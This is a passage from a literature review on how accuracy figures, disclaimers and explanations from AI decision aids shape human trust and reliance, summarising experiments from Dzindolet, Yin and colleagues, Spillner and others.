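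The benefit of counts may also come from the particular numbers shown. Cao and colleagues calculated the second count by applying the aid's confidence twice, so a confidence of 72 percent became 72 cases, of which 51 were really benign. By the same method, 95 percent becomes 95 cases, of which about 90 are benign. The percentages differ by 23 points but the final counts differ by 39, and participants may have reacted to this larger gap rather than to the use of counts. Telling them that the aid is right in 72 of 100 similar cases would be a cleaner comparison with "72 percent." Each group also had only about a dozen people, most of them young and well educated.

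*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides more recent evidence on plain numbers, but did not compare them with counts. Participants solved visual pattern puzzles with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Those who saw the system's predicted probability recovered from 37.5 percent of its wrong predictions, compared with 16.2 percent for those who read explanations written by a language model. But the group with explanations agreed with more of the system's correct predictions, 84.2 percent against 75.8 percent. Overall accuracy rose from 24.6 percent without AI to between 53.5 and 60.5 percent with it, and did not differ significantly between the kinds of AI support, so the explanations had no clear overall advantage over the number. The explanations differed from the number in content as well as form, so the comparison tests the effect of adding reasons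 more than the effect of making the same information concrete.

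## Telling users how accurate an aid is, how it was built and where it fails

Besides presenting facts through counts, analogies or vivid cases, a designer can give users facts they did not have, such as how often the aid is right, what data its developers trained it on, or what makes it fail. These are "details about a system" in the most literal sense, and in Lee and See's terms they are information about performance and process. Whether they raise or lower trust should depend on what the facts are and what the user assumed before learning them.

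### Explaining why an aid makes mistakes

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University. The students used an automated decision aid to help them judge whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless they had learned why the aid might err. Knowing the reason increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when the aid did not deserve their trust.

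Knowing the cause of an error can make trust more accurate if the user can recognize that cause. A doctor who learns that the wrist aid mistakes growth plates for fractures can check its advice on children and follow it on adults. But the students' trust also rose when it should not have, so the explanation may have partly led them to excuse the aid's errors. Hunsicker and colleagues found that errors lower trust by violating expectations, and people who expect some errors are less surprised by them.

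The explanation therefore raised trust whether or not the aid was reliable. This is useful when people have abandoned a reliable aid after a few mistakes, because it corrects their distrust. With an unreliable aid, the same explanation produces overtrust, and a company selling such an aid has a strong incentive to give that explanation.

### A stated accuracy figure, before and after use

Developers of AI models usually test them on held-out data, cases set aside during training, and report the share the model gets right. The model may do worse in ordinary use, where the cases can look different. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested whether the reported accuracy affects people's trust, and whether it still does after people learn how the model performed on their own cases.

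In the first experiment, 1,994 people recruited online predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 cases, they read about the two people, made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then change their own. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy. Others read that it had been right in 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent of a large set of cases. All four figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with those accuracies, but the models made identical predictions for the 40 cases. After 20 cases, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80 percent.

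Before they saw that screen, people who had read an accuracy figure of 90 or 95 percent followed the model more often than the others. People who had read 60 or 70 percent did not differ detectably from those who had read no figure, perhaps because people who see no figure already assume that a model is mediocre.

The effect shrank once people had seen the model's score. The model's stated accuracy accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in how often people switched to its answer in the first half, but only 1.4 percent in the second. Its share of the variation in reported trust fell from about 5 percent to less than 1 percent. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference, though Yin and colleagues note that much higher stakes, such as a doctor's life-or-death decisions, might.

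Two features of the experiment make this result harder to interpret. Participants rated their trust in both halves only at the end, so the score of 80 percent may have influenced how they remembered the first half. They also never learned whether the model was right in any single case. They saw its "observed" accuracy only as another number on a screen, although it described cases they had just judged themselves. A doctor who watches the wrist aid miss an obvious fracture may react more strongly than one who reads a summary.

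In the second experiment, 757 people used a model that got either 55 or 100 percent of the first 20 cases right. After a perfect score, people who had read that the model was 90 percent accurate followed it more than those who had read 60 percent. After a score of 55 percent, the two groups no longer differed significantly. The third experiment, with 1,042 people, used stated accuracies of 50 and 90 percent, and the stated figure affected how much people followed the model even after a score of 55 percent. Poor results therefore weaken the effect of an inflated accuracy claim but may not remove it.

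In the third experiment, the model's score in the first half also affected how much people trusted and followed it in the second, whatever accuracy figure they had read beforehand. Yin and colleagues found that the data best fit the idea that people compare the model's score with their own and trust the model more if it did better. However, when the model scored far below its stated accuracy, beating the user's score was not enough to raise trust. The wrist aid's score could therefore raise a junior doctor's trust but not a specialist's. This analysis was exploratory, but it agrees with Lee and Moray's finding that reliance depends on the difference between trust in the automation and confidence in oneself.

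A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of error an aid makes. A wrist aid that is right 80 percent of the time might miss many fractures, or find many that do not exist. Yin and colleagues cite a survey by Kay and others on four imaginary applications. When judging whether a system's performance was acceptable, people tended to put more weight on recall (the share of real cases the system finds) than on precision (the share of its alarms that are correct). Two aids with the same accuracy could therefore deserve different levels of trust, and could receive them if designers reported recall and precision separately.

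### Information about training and testing

Some facts about how developers built a system impress people more than they should. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy and others in which people chose between pairs of imaginary models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. They generally paid most attention to the size of the training data, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy, and less often considered whether the training data were relevant. But an aid that reads wrist X-rays may well work better in a children's hospital if it was trained on 10,000 X-rays of children rather than a million of adults.

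Ashoori and Weisz (2019), in *In AI We Trust?*, asked 320 people to rate written scenarios in which AI helped to make a decision or made it alone. Each person read one scenario about planning meals and one about setting a prison sentence. The researchers varied six other features at random. One was whether people were told they could find out where the training data came from, how much of it the developers had used and how accurate the model was, or were told that none of this information would be available.

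People rated trustworthiness at 2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, when the information was available and 2.0 when it was not. They also rated the use of AI as more technically competent (2.6 against 2.2) and liked the process more (2.4 against 1.9). Ashoori and Weisz describe the effect on trust as large, but it is medium-sized by the thresholds they cite. The information still influenced trustworthiness more than any other factor in the study, slightly ahead of the stakes of the decision and whether people could examine how the model reached its result. Information about the model's confidence made no significant difference to trustworthiness overall, though it helped somewhat when the AI made the decision alone.

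These ratings are reactions to a promise of information, and no participant read what the training data were or how accurate the model was. A developer could keep the promise by publishing an accuracy of 55 percent, which might well lower trust. The promise was also compared with an open refusal to disclose anything. One participant wrote of the refusal, "It makes me think they are hiding something." Some of the difference may therefore come from distrust of secrecy, and a scenario that did not mention disclosure might have scored higher than the refusal did.

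The trustworthiness scale has another problem. One of its four statements was that the decision maker needed more information about how the developers had trained and tested the model. People who had just read that this information would be available had an obvious reason to disagree, and disagreeing raised their score. This cannot explain the whole effect, because the ratings of competence and liking, which did not include the statement, rose by at least as much.

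Scenario studies randomly assign people to read different versions of a system's description, so a difference in ratings shows that the description caused it. Researchers can also compare many features easily. But the readers do not use the system or depend on it, so they are not vulnerable in the way that Lee and See's definition of trust requires. Their ratings measure first impressions and cannot show whether they would follow the system's advice, or what would happen to their trust after its first serious mistake.

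Users are most likely to find these facts in model documentation, a written summary of a model's training data, test results and intended uses. Researchers have proposed documentation as a way to help people use AI appropriately, but *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) noted that no experiment had yet conclusively shown whether such information was useful, or to whom. The study tested how detailed information about a system and its recommendations affects trust among people with different levels of mathematical and technical knowledge. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the finding that too much information about a model led people to follow both its right and its wrong recommendations more often. If so, documentation would reduce underreliance but increase overreliance.

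A safety label would condense the documentation into a grade or seal that users could read at a glance. But the wrist aid would carry the same seal whether the X-ray was sharp or blurred, so the seal could not help a doctor tell the aid's good advice from its bad. If labels work like stated accuracy figures, they will also matter most before people have used the system.

### Ranges and finer estimates over a week of use

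Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, studied people who used a decision aid in their own work, with their own income at stake. They recruited 51 gig drivers, who carry passengers or make deliveries through apps such as Uber and DoorDash, in four US cities. The aid recommended when to work and estimated how much the driver would earn, based on what other drivers had earned at those times. The researchers did not emphasize that it used AI or optimization. All drivers saw an average for each hour, and each driver saw one of four versions of the summary:

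- **Weekly estimate:** average earnings for the week.
- **Daily estimates:** average earnings for each day.
- **Ranges:** low, average and high estimates for the week and for each hour.
- **Hedged ranges:** the same ranges, with wording about what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average, instead of what "you" would earn.

Chen and colleagues measured trust before the drivers used the aid, on each of seven working days, and again at the end. Before using the aid, drivers who saw ranges rated their trust at 4.18 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.34 for those who saw only the weekly estimate. The researchers had expected ranges to lower trust by making the aid's possible errors more visible. The hedged wording canceled the gain from ranges, with a rating of 3.37. Drivers who saw daily estimates averaged 3.63, which was not significantly different from the weekly version.

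After seven days of use, no two versions differed significantly in trust. In the researchers' model, average trust was 3.52 with ranges and 3.59 with the weekly estimate. The initial 0.84-point lead for ranges was gone, but the researchers asked different questions before and after, so the scores cannot show whether trust rose or fell. The groups had only about a dozen drivers each, and 18 of the 51 dropped out before the end, so the study could have missed a small lasting difference.

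Three of the four interviewed drivers who had seen ranges liked them and said they had focused to some extent on the high estimate more than the average. The ranges may therefore have raised trust at first partly by showing drivers an attractive number, and not only by showing how uncertain the estimates were. One of the three later lost trust, largely because the low estimates seemed implausibly low.

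The drivers' own results also affected their trust. Early in the study, they trusted the aid about half a point more on days when they thought they had earned at least as much as it had estimated than on other days. In the researchers' model, this difference shrank by about 0.12 points a day, which would erase it between the fourth and fifth days. It may have shrunk because disappointed drivers dropped out, leaving those who trusted the aid anyway, rather than because results stopped mattering. Several drivers said in interviews that the first day or two had determined how willing they were to follow the schedule for the rest of the study.

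Drivers who saw daily estimates or hedged ranges did not trust the aid more than those who saw the weekly estimate, but they were significantly more likely to keep relying on it from one day to the next. Chen and colleagues suggest that these versions gave drivers more realistic expectations. However, they counted any driver who did not complete the next day's survey as no longer relying on the aid, even if the driver was only tired of surveys. The result may therefore partly reflect which drivers stayed in the study.

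### Overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases

Users cannot tell from a system's overall accuracy which of its recommendations to doubt. The wrist aid, for example, does worse on blurred images, but a doctor who knows only its overall accuracy would not know this. Giving the doctor a separate figure for those images should improve the resolution of the doctor's trust.

Behzad and colleagues tested this difference with 272 people, who judged whether individuals in California earned more than $80,000 a year from details such as age, education and type of work. One group worked alone. The other four saw recommendations from an AI aid that was right in 32 of the 40 scored cases. The first of these four groups saw only the recommendations. The second also read at the start that the aid was 80 percent accurate, and the third also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation. The fourth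 also saw the aid's overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar individuals, which the researchers calculated with a second model trained to recognize where the aid tended to be wrong.

Everyone learned after each decision whether they had been right. The researchers designed the aid's eight errors to be of two kinds. In four, the confidence and the accuracy for similar individuals were below 80 percent, which gave people a reason for doubt. In the other four, these figures were misleadingly high.

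The last three columns of the table show the odds of following the aid relative to the group that saw only recommendations. The odds are the number of times people followed the aid divided by the number of times they did not. For example, someone who follows 80 of 100 recommendations has odds of 4 to 1. Doubling the odds to 8 to 1 means following about 89.

| Information shown | Average score out of 40 | Odds of following right advice | Odds of following wrong advice with a low figure | Odds of following wrong advice with a high figure |
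|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 31.2 | – | – | – |
| Recommendation only | 31.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 31.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence in each recommendation | 33.0 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy for similar individuals | 32.6 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

People who read the aid's overall accuracy followed its advice more, by about the same proportion whether the advice was right or wrong, though only the increase for right advice was statistically significant. Their scores hardly changed. Behzad and colleagues write that any level of information about the aid's performance improved people's results, but in their figures the group that read the overall accuracy did not score significantly better than people with no aid.

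The confidence figures and the figures for similar individuals raised scores significantly above those of people who worked alone. Both groups also scored slightly higher than the aid's own score of 32, though Behzad and colleagues did not test that difference. People who saw the figures followed right advice more often and rejected more of the wrong advice that came with a low figure. But when the figure was misleadingly high, they followed wrong advice more often than people who had seen no figure. Such details help only as far as they are accurate, and a doctor who learns to depend on them becomes easier to mislead when they are inaccurate. Behzad and colleagues prefer the figures for similar individuals, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how they handled wrong advice.

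Reported trust did not differ significantly between the groups, even though reliance did. Yin and colleagues had found that a stated accuracy raised both. The groups here were much smaller, with about 50 people each, and participants answered the trust questions only after making 40 decisions with feedback and seeing their final score. What they had learned about the aid by then may have affected their trust more than what they had read at the start.

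### Disclaimers

Many AI products carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports 378 responses from 52 people to short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and others had one at the end, in ordinary or bold type, or in a banner at the top. The disclaimer on the AI texts warned that the information might be inaccurate or incomplete.

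Trust was generally high, averaging 3.94 on a five-point scale. Medical texts earned the most trust, at 4.15, compared with 3.85 for finance and 3.84 for AI. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect on how much people thought it had influenced them. Ratings of this influence ranged from 3.12 out of 5 with no disclaimer to 3.40 with bold type. The 3.12 rating is a reason to doubt this measure, because people who saw no disclaimer still reported that it had moderately influenced them.

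Todkar argues that disclaimers can backfire, because some participants took them as a sign of honesty. One respondent gained confidence because the AI seemed aware of its limitations. Dzindolet and colleagues' students similarly trusted an aid more once they knew why it might fail. But Todkar's evidence is a few written comments in an exploratory study. To show that disclaimers create overconfidence, a researcher would have to find that people trust the same inaccurate text more with a disclaimer than without one. Todkar's texts gave ordinary general guidance, so high trust in them may have been reasonable.

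A disclaimer that appears in the same words on every text has the same weakness as an overall accuracy figure. Even if people notice and believe it, it can only lower their trust in good and bad information alike.

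## Explaining single recommendations in more or less detail

Unlike a disclaimer or an overall accuracy figure, an explanation can change from one X-ray to the next. When the wrist aid reports a fracture, its screen can also show that the outline of the bone breaks off near the thumb, and the doctor can look there. If concrete details ever help people judge a recommendation, these should, because they concern the recommendation the doctor has to accept or reject. The designer still has to decide how much to explain and how specific to be.

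### How much to explain

In a large university class, some students got lower homework grades than others because their teaching assistant was stricter. The instructor calmed them by promising to adjust the grades statistically, but upset them again by announcing the original grades alongside the adjusted ones. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec based an experiment on this episode. In an online course, 103 learners graded their own essays and each other's, and an algorithm then adjusted the peer grades to account for strict, lenient and inaccurate graders.

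Each learner saw the resulting grade with one of three amounts of information, then rated their trust in the grading from 0 to 6. The shortest version showed only the grade. The middle version added a paragraph about how the algorithm adjusts for graders' bias and accuracy. The longest version also showed the peers' original grades and how the algorithm had changed them.

The amount of information had no significant effect on trust overall, but it did affect trust among disappointed learners, whose grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves.

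| Information shown | Average trust, disappointed learners | Average trust, other learners |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, procedure and peers' original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

With the shortest and longest versions of the explanation, disappointed learners trusted the grading about one standard deviation less than the others did, but the gap disappeared with the middle version. Kizilcec concludes that a system should reveal neither too little nor too much. The result also fits Hunsicker and colleagues' finding that errors lower trust by violating expectations, since the explanation helped only the learners whose grades had violated theirs.

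But the three versions differed in content as well as amount. The middle version told disappointed learners that the algorithm had already corrected for strict graders, which is a reason to accept a low grade. The longest version may have drawn their attention back to the low grades, as Kizilcec suggests. The averages are also uncertain, because the six groups in the table had only 103 people in total. Kizilcec compared disappointed learners with the others within each version, but reports no direct test of whether disappointed learners trusted the longest version less than the middle one.

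In *Why should I trust you?*, Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues (2024) varied the length of explanations in two experiments. They expected short explanations to work better because of information overload, the confusion people feel when they get more information than they can process. In the first experiment, 249 people got a recommended nutrition and wellness plan from an invented company's website. Some read a 55-word explanation that listed the main factors behind the recommendation, and others read a 120-word version that also described the calculation. In the second, 235 people got a car insurance recommendation with an explanation of either 53 or 398 words.

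Contrary to the prediction, people who got the longer explanations felt they understood the system better and felt more assured about it. In the statistical model, the coefficients for these two effects were 0.25 and 0.28 in the first experiment, and 0.45 and 0.52 in the second, where the explanations differed more in length. The ratings themselves differed modestly. When the insurance explanation appeared automatically, the average understanding rating was 3.62 with the short version and 3.88 with the long one, a difference of less than half a standard deviation.

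The advantage disappeared when people had to press a button to see the explanation. Average understanding was then 3.64 with the short version and 3.59 with the long one. In a 2025 summary of the work, Nizette and colleagues say information overload is the likely reason. But some people may not have pressed the button, in which case the length of the explanation could not have affected them.

The evidence that the longer explanations raised trust is indirect. In the model, detail increases assurance, and people who felt more assured also rated the system as more competent. Multiplying the coefficients along this path in the first experiment gives 0.28 × 0.61, or about 0.17. However, the researchers randomized only the length of the explanation. People who thought the system competent for other reasons may have felt more assured because of that, so the link from assurance to perceived competence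 may not be causal. The recommendations also had no right answer, so the experiments cannot show whether the system deserved more trust.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) found higher median trust with shorter explanations, though it studied machines that act on their own rather than decision aids. The analysis covers 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations of what the machines did. Another read shorter, contrastive explanations, which give only the reason a machine did one thing rather than another. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17.

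A third group read no explanations. Their trust was between that of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. The paper nevertheless concludes that full explanations reduced trust compared with none. There is better evidence for a related effect in two of the six scenarios, where people who read full explanations were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who read nothing. The analysis excluded 27 people because their answers to different trust questions did not match, which could have affected the results.

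These findings are compatible with Nizette and colleagues' if the effect of a short explanation depends on what it leaves out. A contrastive explanation omits facts that had no bearing on the choice between two actions. The short explanations on the invented websites omitted how the system arrived at its recommendation. Several participants wrote that they needed such details before they could trust advice from an AI.

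### Specific reasons and similar cases

An explanation can also be more or less specific without changing in length. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, studied this with online ads and loan applications. For example, a specific reason for showing someone an ad is that they visited basketballnews.com, while a general one is that they visit sports websites. In the first study, 216 people answered six questions about ads and six about rejected loan applications. Each question offered two explanations that differed in specificity, in the number of factors they listed (three or six) and in format.

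People preferred general reasons for ads and specific reasons for loan decisions. The usual model for such choices implies that, if two explanations differed only in this way, the average participant would pick the general reason for an ad about 59 percent of the time and the specific reason for a loan decision about 66 percent of the time. In a second study with 960 people, participants again preferred specific reasons for loan decisions, whether the lender had approved or refused the loan and whether the sum was large or small. They also preferred moderately detailed explanations with six factors to explanations with three in nearly every comparison.

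Ramon and colleagues think the stage of the purchase explains the difference. People who see an ad are still thinking about products in general terms, while people who have applied for a loan are thinking about particulars. People may also find it intrusive to see a list of the websites they have visited, while loan applicants expect the lender to have looked at their income.

These results show which explanation participants would want in an imaginary customer's place. The researchers did not measure whether the explanation made anyone trust or accept the algorithm's decision. Preference and trust can differ. In the experiment with the robot and the drone, people preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and they rated the quality of both kinds about equally, but those who read contrastive explanations trusted the machines more.

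The most concrete reason an aid can give is an actual case. The wrist aid could show three earlier X-rays that resemble the new one, all from patients with confirmed fractures, instead of listing features of the bone. In a 2021 experiment, Wang and Yin compared four kinds of explanation, including similar cases. They measured trust calibration by whether people followed the AI when it was right and rejected its advice when it was wrong. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, report that calibration did not improve with similar cases or with counterfactuals, which state what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer. The other two kinds, which showed how much each factor mattered, helped slightly, but only in a task that participants knew more about.

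In the 2024 study of explanation styles described earlier, examples helped people accept good advice but not resist bad advice. Neither experiment suggests that people spot an aid's errors better with a concrete case than with a list of factors.

### Explanations that explain nothing

An explanation can persuade people even when it contains no real reason. The psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues tested this in 1978 with 120 people who were about to use a library's copying machine. A researcher asked to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 percent of people agreed if they were given no explanation, 94 percent agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 percent agreed if the researcher said "because I have to make copies," which doesn't explain the need to go first.

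*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect with an app that recommends meals. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used the app to plan a diet for an imaginary mother. One group read real explanations, such as that the algorithm used her age, weight and height to calculate her minimum calorie intake. Another read empty explanations, such as that her details "are necessary for the algorithm." The third group read no explanations.

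All ten people who read real explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, as did nine of the ten who read empty ones. Only two of the ten who read no explanation agreed. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Four people in each group with explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

However, one of the "empty" explanations promised that the user would get the best result from the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have responded to the promise rather than to the mere presence of an explanation. Each group had ten people, all with a background in information technology. Eiband and colleagues did no significance tests and presented the result as a reason for larger studies.

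Larger studies followed. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practice choosing the best age for others to start drawing US Social Security benefits. After each practice question, a third read a useful explanation, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. Another third read an empty one, for example that filing at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run, and the rest read none. Everyone then took a test without help. Their answers were off by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none.

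People learned something from the useful explanations that they did not learn from the empty ones, but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the AI agent, with averages within half a point of each other on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction is not the same as trust, and the questions were partly about whether people had enjoyed the agent. Still, the result suggests that people do not necessarily notice when an explanation is empty, at least in a subject they know little about.

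In Pias, Akter and colleagues' *The Drawback of Insight* (2024), 225 people rated how much they agreed with an AI's labels for blurred photographs. Of these labels, 80 percent were correct. One group saw only the label, such as "trophy." Another read that the object was a trophy because it looked like a trophy, and a third read that it had a gold-colored cup and a white square base. According to the paper's subtitle, detailed explanations can reduce agreement, but Pias and colleagues found this only among people who were less comfortable with technology, or more prone to anxiety and other unpleasant emotions. These people agreed more with labels that came without an explanation.

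Among people prone to unpleasant emotions, empty explanations reduced agreement about as much as detailed ones did. In the statistical model, each additional unit of this proneness lowered the effect of an explanation by 0.15 if it was empty and 0.13 if it was meaningful. So getting any explanation seems to have put these people off, regardless of how detailed it was. Shymanski and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that empty explanations strongly increase agreement with an AI, but Pias and colleagues do not report such a result.

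Other research suggests that empty or poor explanations do not always increase trust. According to Shymanski and colleagues, Bingjie Liu found in 2021 that empty explanations raised trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when they thought a machine had. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (*My, my, how can I resist you?*) asked people to judge whether songs were winners or losers in the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations, which sound plausible but do not reflect how the AI reached its answer. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, 2019) found that people underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier when its explanations made little sense to a human.

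The difference may depend on whether people can check the explanation. They can see when an AI has highlighted the wrong part of a picture, and most people have opinions about songs. But a user told that an algorithm needs certain details has nothing to check that statement against. If this is the reason, companies have a bad incentive to give empty explanations, because these are safer for them than poor ones.

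Even genuine explanations do not reliably increase trust. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people rated their trust in a system before and after seeing its explanations, which were given as rules, a visual display or ordinary language. Trust ratings rose with all three formats. With rules, the average rose from 56.4 to 59.9, a little under half a standard deviation. Familiarity ratings also rose, so some of the gain in trust may have come from practice.

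But in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding explanations never raised people's self-reported trust in a classifier. Explanations lowered trust in a classifier that was right 97 percent of the time and made no difference to trust in one that was right 3 percent of the time. The paper suggests that people expect an algorithm to reason as a human would. The accurate classifier relied on statistical patterns, so seeing its real reasons may have disappointed people who had been satisfied with its answers.

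### Reasons compared with results

Ahn and colleagues tested whether people follow an AI more when they learn its reasons or when they learn how its predictions turn out. They ran the same experiment twice, with 800 and then 711 people, using speed-dating records as Yin and colleagues had. Participants estimated how likely each of ten couples was to want a second date. They then saw the AI's prediction for each couple and could revise their estimate.

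Some participants also saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most to the AI's predictions in general. Others saw a chart of the factors behind its prediction for that particular couple, and the rest saw no chart. In each group, some people learned the actual outcome after each final estimate.

Learning the outcomes increased the weight that people gave to the AI's advice by about 0.30 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second. The charts increased it by 0.09 to 0.15. Only one of these four increases was statistically significant, but since all four were positive, the charts probably had a small effect. Charts explaining the advice about a particular couple had no detectably larger effect than general ones.

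The AI's predictions improved people's estimates in every group. Their errors shrank by 14.6 percent when they saw neither charts nor outcomes, and by up to 22.1 percent when they saw both. But the charts had no significant effect on accuracy in either experiment, and the outcomes improved it significantly only in the first. People who learned the outcomes followed the AI noticeably more but became only slightly more accurate.

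Feedback on outcomes raised trust here partly because the AI was usually better than the participants. When following the AI made someone's estimate worse, that person followed it less for the next couple of estimates. Feedback on a poor aid would therefore probably lower trust in it, as Lee and See's idea of appropriate trust requires. The main drawback of feedback is that it often comes too late. A doctor may get the specialist's report on a wrist within days, but a doctor who uses an aid to predict a patient's risk of heart disease may wait decades to learn the outcome.

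### Whether people read the explanation

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) discovered by accident that an explanation cannot help people who do not read it. They asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants saw a student's grades and background, made a first choice, saw the recommendation of an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases, and then made a final choice. The analysis covers 283 people. Some saw no explanation, while others saw the most important factors highlighted in the student's data, shown in a bar chart or described in text.

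To identify careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling readers to choose the wrong answer. Of those who passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent missed it. Yet they solved the tasks about as well as people who had done them in a laboratory, so they were not simply careless. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so nobody had much reason to read on.

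The time people spent supports this reading. They took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed, and in 45 percent of all cases they took less than five seconds. A doctor might likewise read the wrist aid's reasons only when its advice is surprising. This would save time, but the doctor would miss any error that the aid also made.

When the AI disagreed with participants' first choice, they switched to its answer 48 percent of the time if it was right and 34 percent if it was wrong. Written explanations were especially persuasive to participants with no previous experience of AI, who switched 77 percent of the time when the AI was right and 73 percent when it was wrong. Participants with experience who read the same explanations switched 51 and 37 percent of the time. Gagan Bansal and colleagues had also reported in 2021 that explanations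 made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

The three kinds of explanation conveyed the same type of information, so the text may have been persuasive because of its form. People also spent about four times as long on their final choice with a text as with no explanation, and about twice as long with highlighting. But Spillner and colleagues tested the text and the bar chart in a second round, with new participants and a different AI model, so some of the difference may come from the recommendations rather than the explanations. The analysis was also exploratory, because they had planned the study to answer other questions.

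### Deciding before or after seeing the advice

The participants in that analysis all made a choice before they saw the AI's. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether deciding first changes the effect of explanations. Its 298 participants did the same task with an equally accurate AI. About half decided first, and the others saw the recommendation immediately. In each group, some people saw an explanation that listed and highlighted the three most important factors, and others saw no explanation. The 146 people who decided first are very probably also in the 2025 analysis, because the group sizes match exactly, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

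Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale after the last task:

| | Saw the advice immediately | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| Explanation | 3.09 | 3.34 |

The explanation raised average trust by 0.14 points among people who decided first, and lowered it by 0.16 points among people who saw the advice immediately. Each change is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the difference between them was statistically significant. Researchers could reach opposite conclusions about the same explanation if they used different procedures. Spillner and colleagues suggest this may be one reason earlier results on explanations and trust conflict.

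Reliance followed a different pattern. Explanations had no significant effect on how often people followed the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Contrary to its advocates' hopes, deciding first multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong recommendation by about 1.6. Trust and reliance were only weakly correlated (0.25).

Spillner and colleagues describe two earlier studies that suggested the opposite. In one, veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had to decide first. In the other, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, forcing people to think first reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Spillner and colleagues propose that people who have already worked through a case are more open to a second opinion. Their 2025 analysis gives some reason to doubt this, since people who had spent longer on their first choice were less likely to abandon it. The stakes may matter too,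 since the radiologists were judging images in their own field, while the online participants earned the same £3 however well they advised imaginary students.

Whatever the reason, the order of decision and advice limits what designers can learn from most experiments on explanations. In nearly all the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave their own answer before seeing the advice. But a doctor who opens an X-ray may find the aid's verdict already on the screen. When people saw the advice first in Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the explanation lowered trust slightly instead of raising it.

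## Length, visible reasoning and citations in language model answers

In most experiments on explanations, the aid gives a label, a number or a yes-or-no verdict, and the researchers or a separate program supply the reasons. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes the answer and the reasons together. It can add names, dates and figures within seconds, whether the answer is right or wrong.

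Language models can produce detailed explanations with little effort, which makes detail a weaker sign of knowledge. A colleague who can explain at length why a wrist is broken has usually had to learn something about bones. In Liao and Sundar's terms, the colleague's explanation is an "expensive" cue, because it takes effort to produce.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, prepared an experiment with 12 factual questions. For each question, they had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, write one paragraph defending the right answer and another defending the wrong answer. People who read these paragraphs without any sources rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

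Kim and colleagues also suggest that chatbots explain their answers without being asked because companies often train language models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The amount of detail therefore depends partly on what readers like. The reasons a chatbot gives are arguments for its answer, not necessarily a record of how the model reached it.

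In a survey by Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), 142 people trusted health information from a language model more than information from health professionals. Participants trusted the same text less when it was labeled as coming from AI than when it was labeled as coming from a professional. They only rated the texts, so the survey cannot show whether anyone would act on them.

### Longer answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can tell from an explanation how likely a model's answer is to be right. Each of the 301 participants read 40 answers and estimated the probability that each was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

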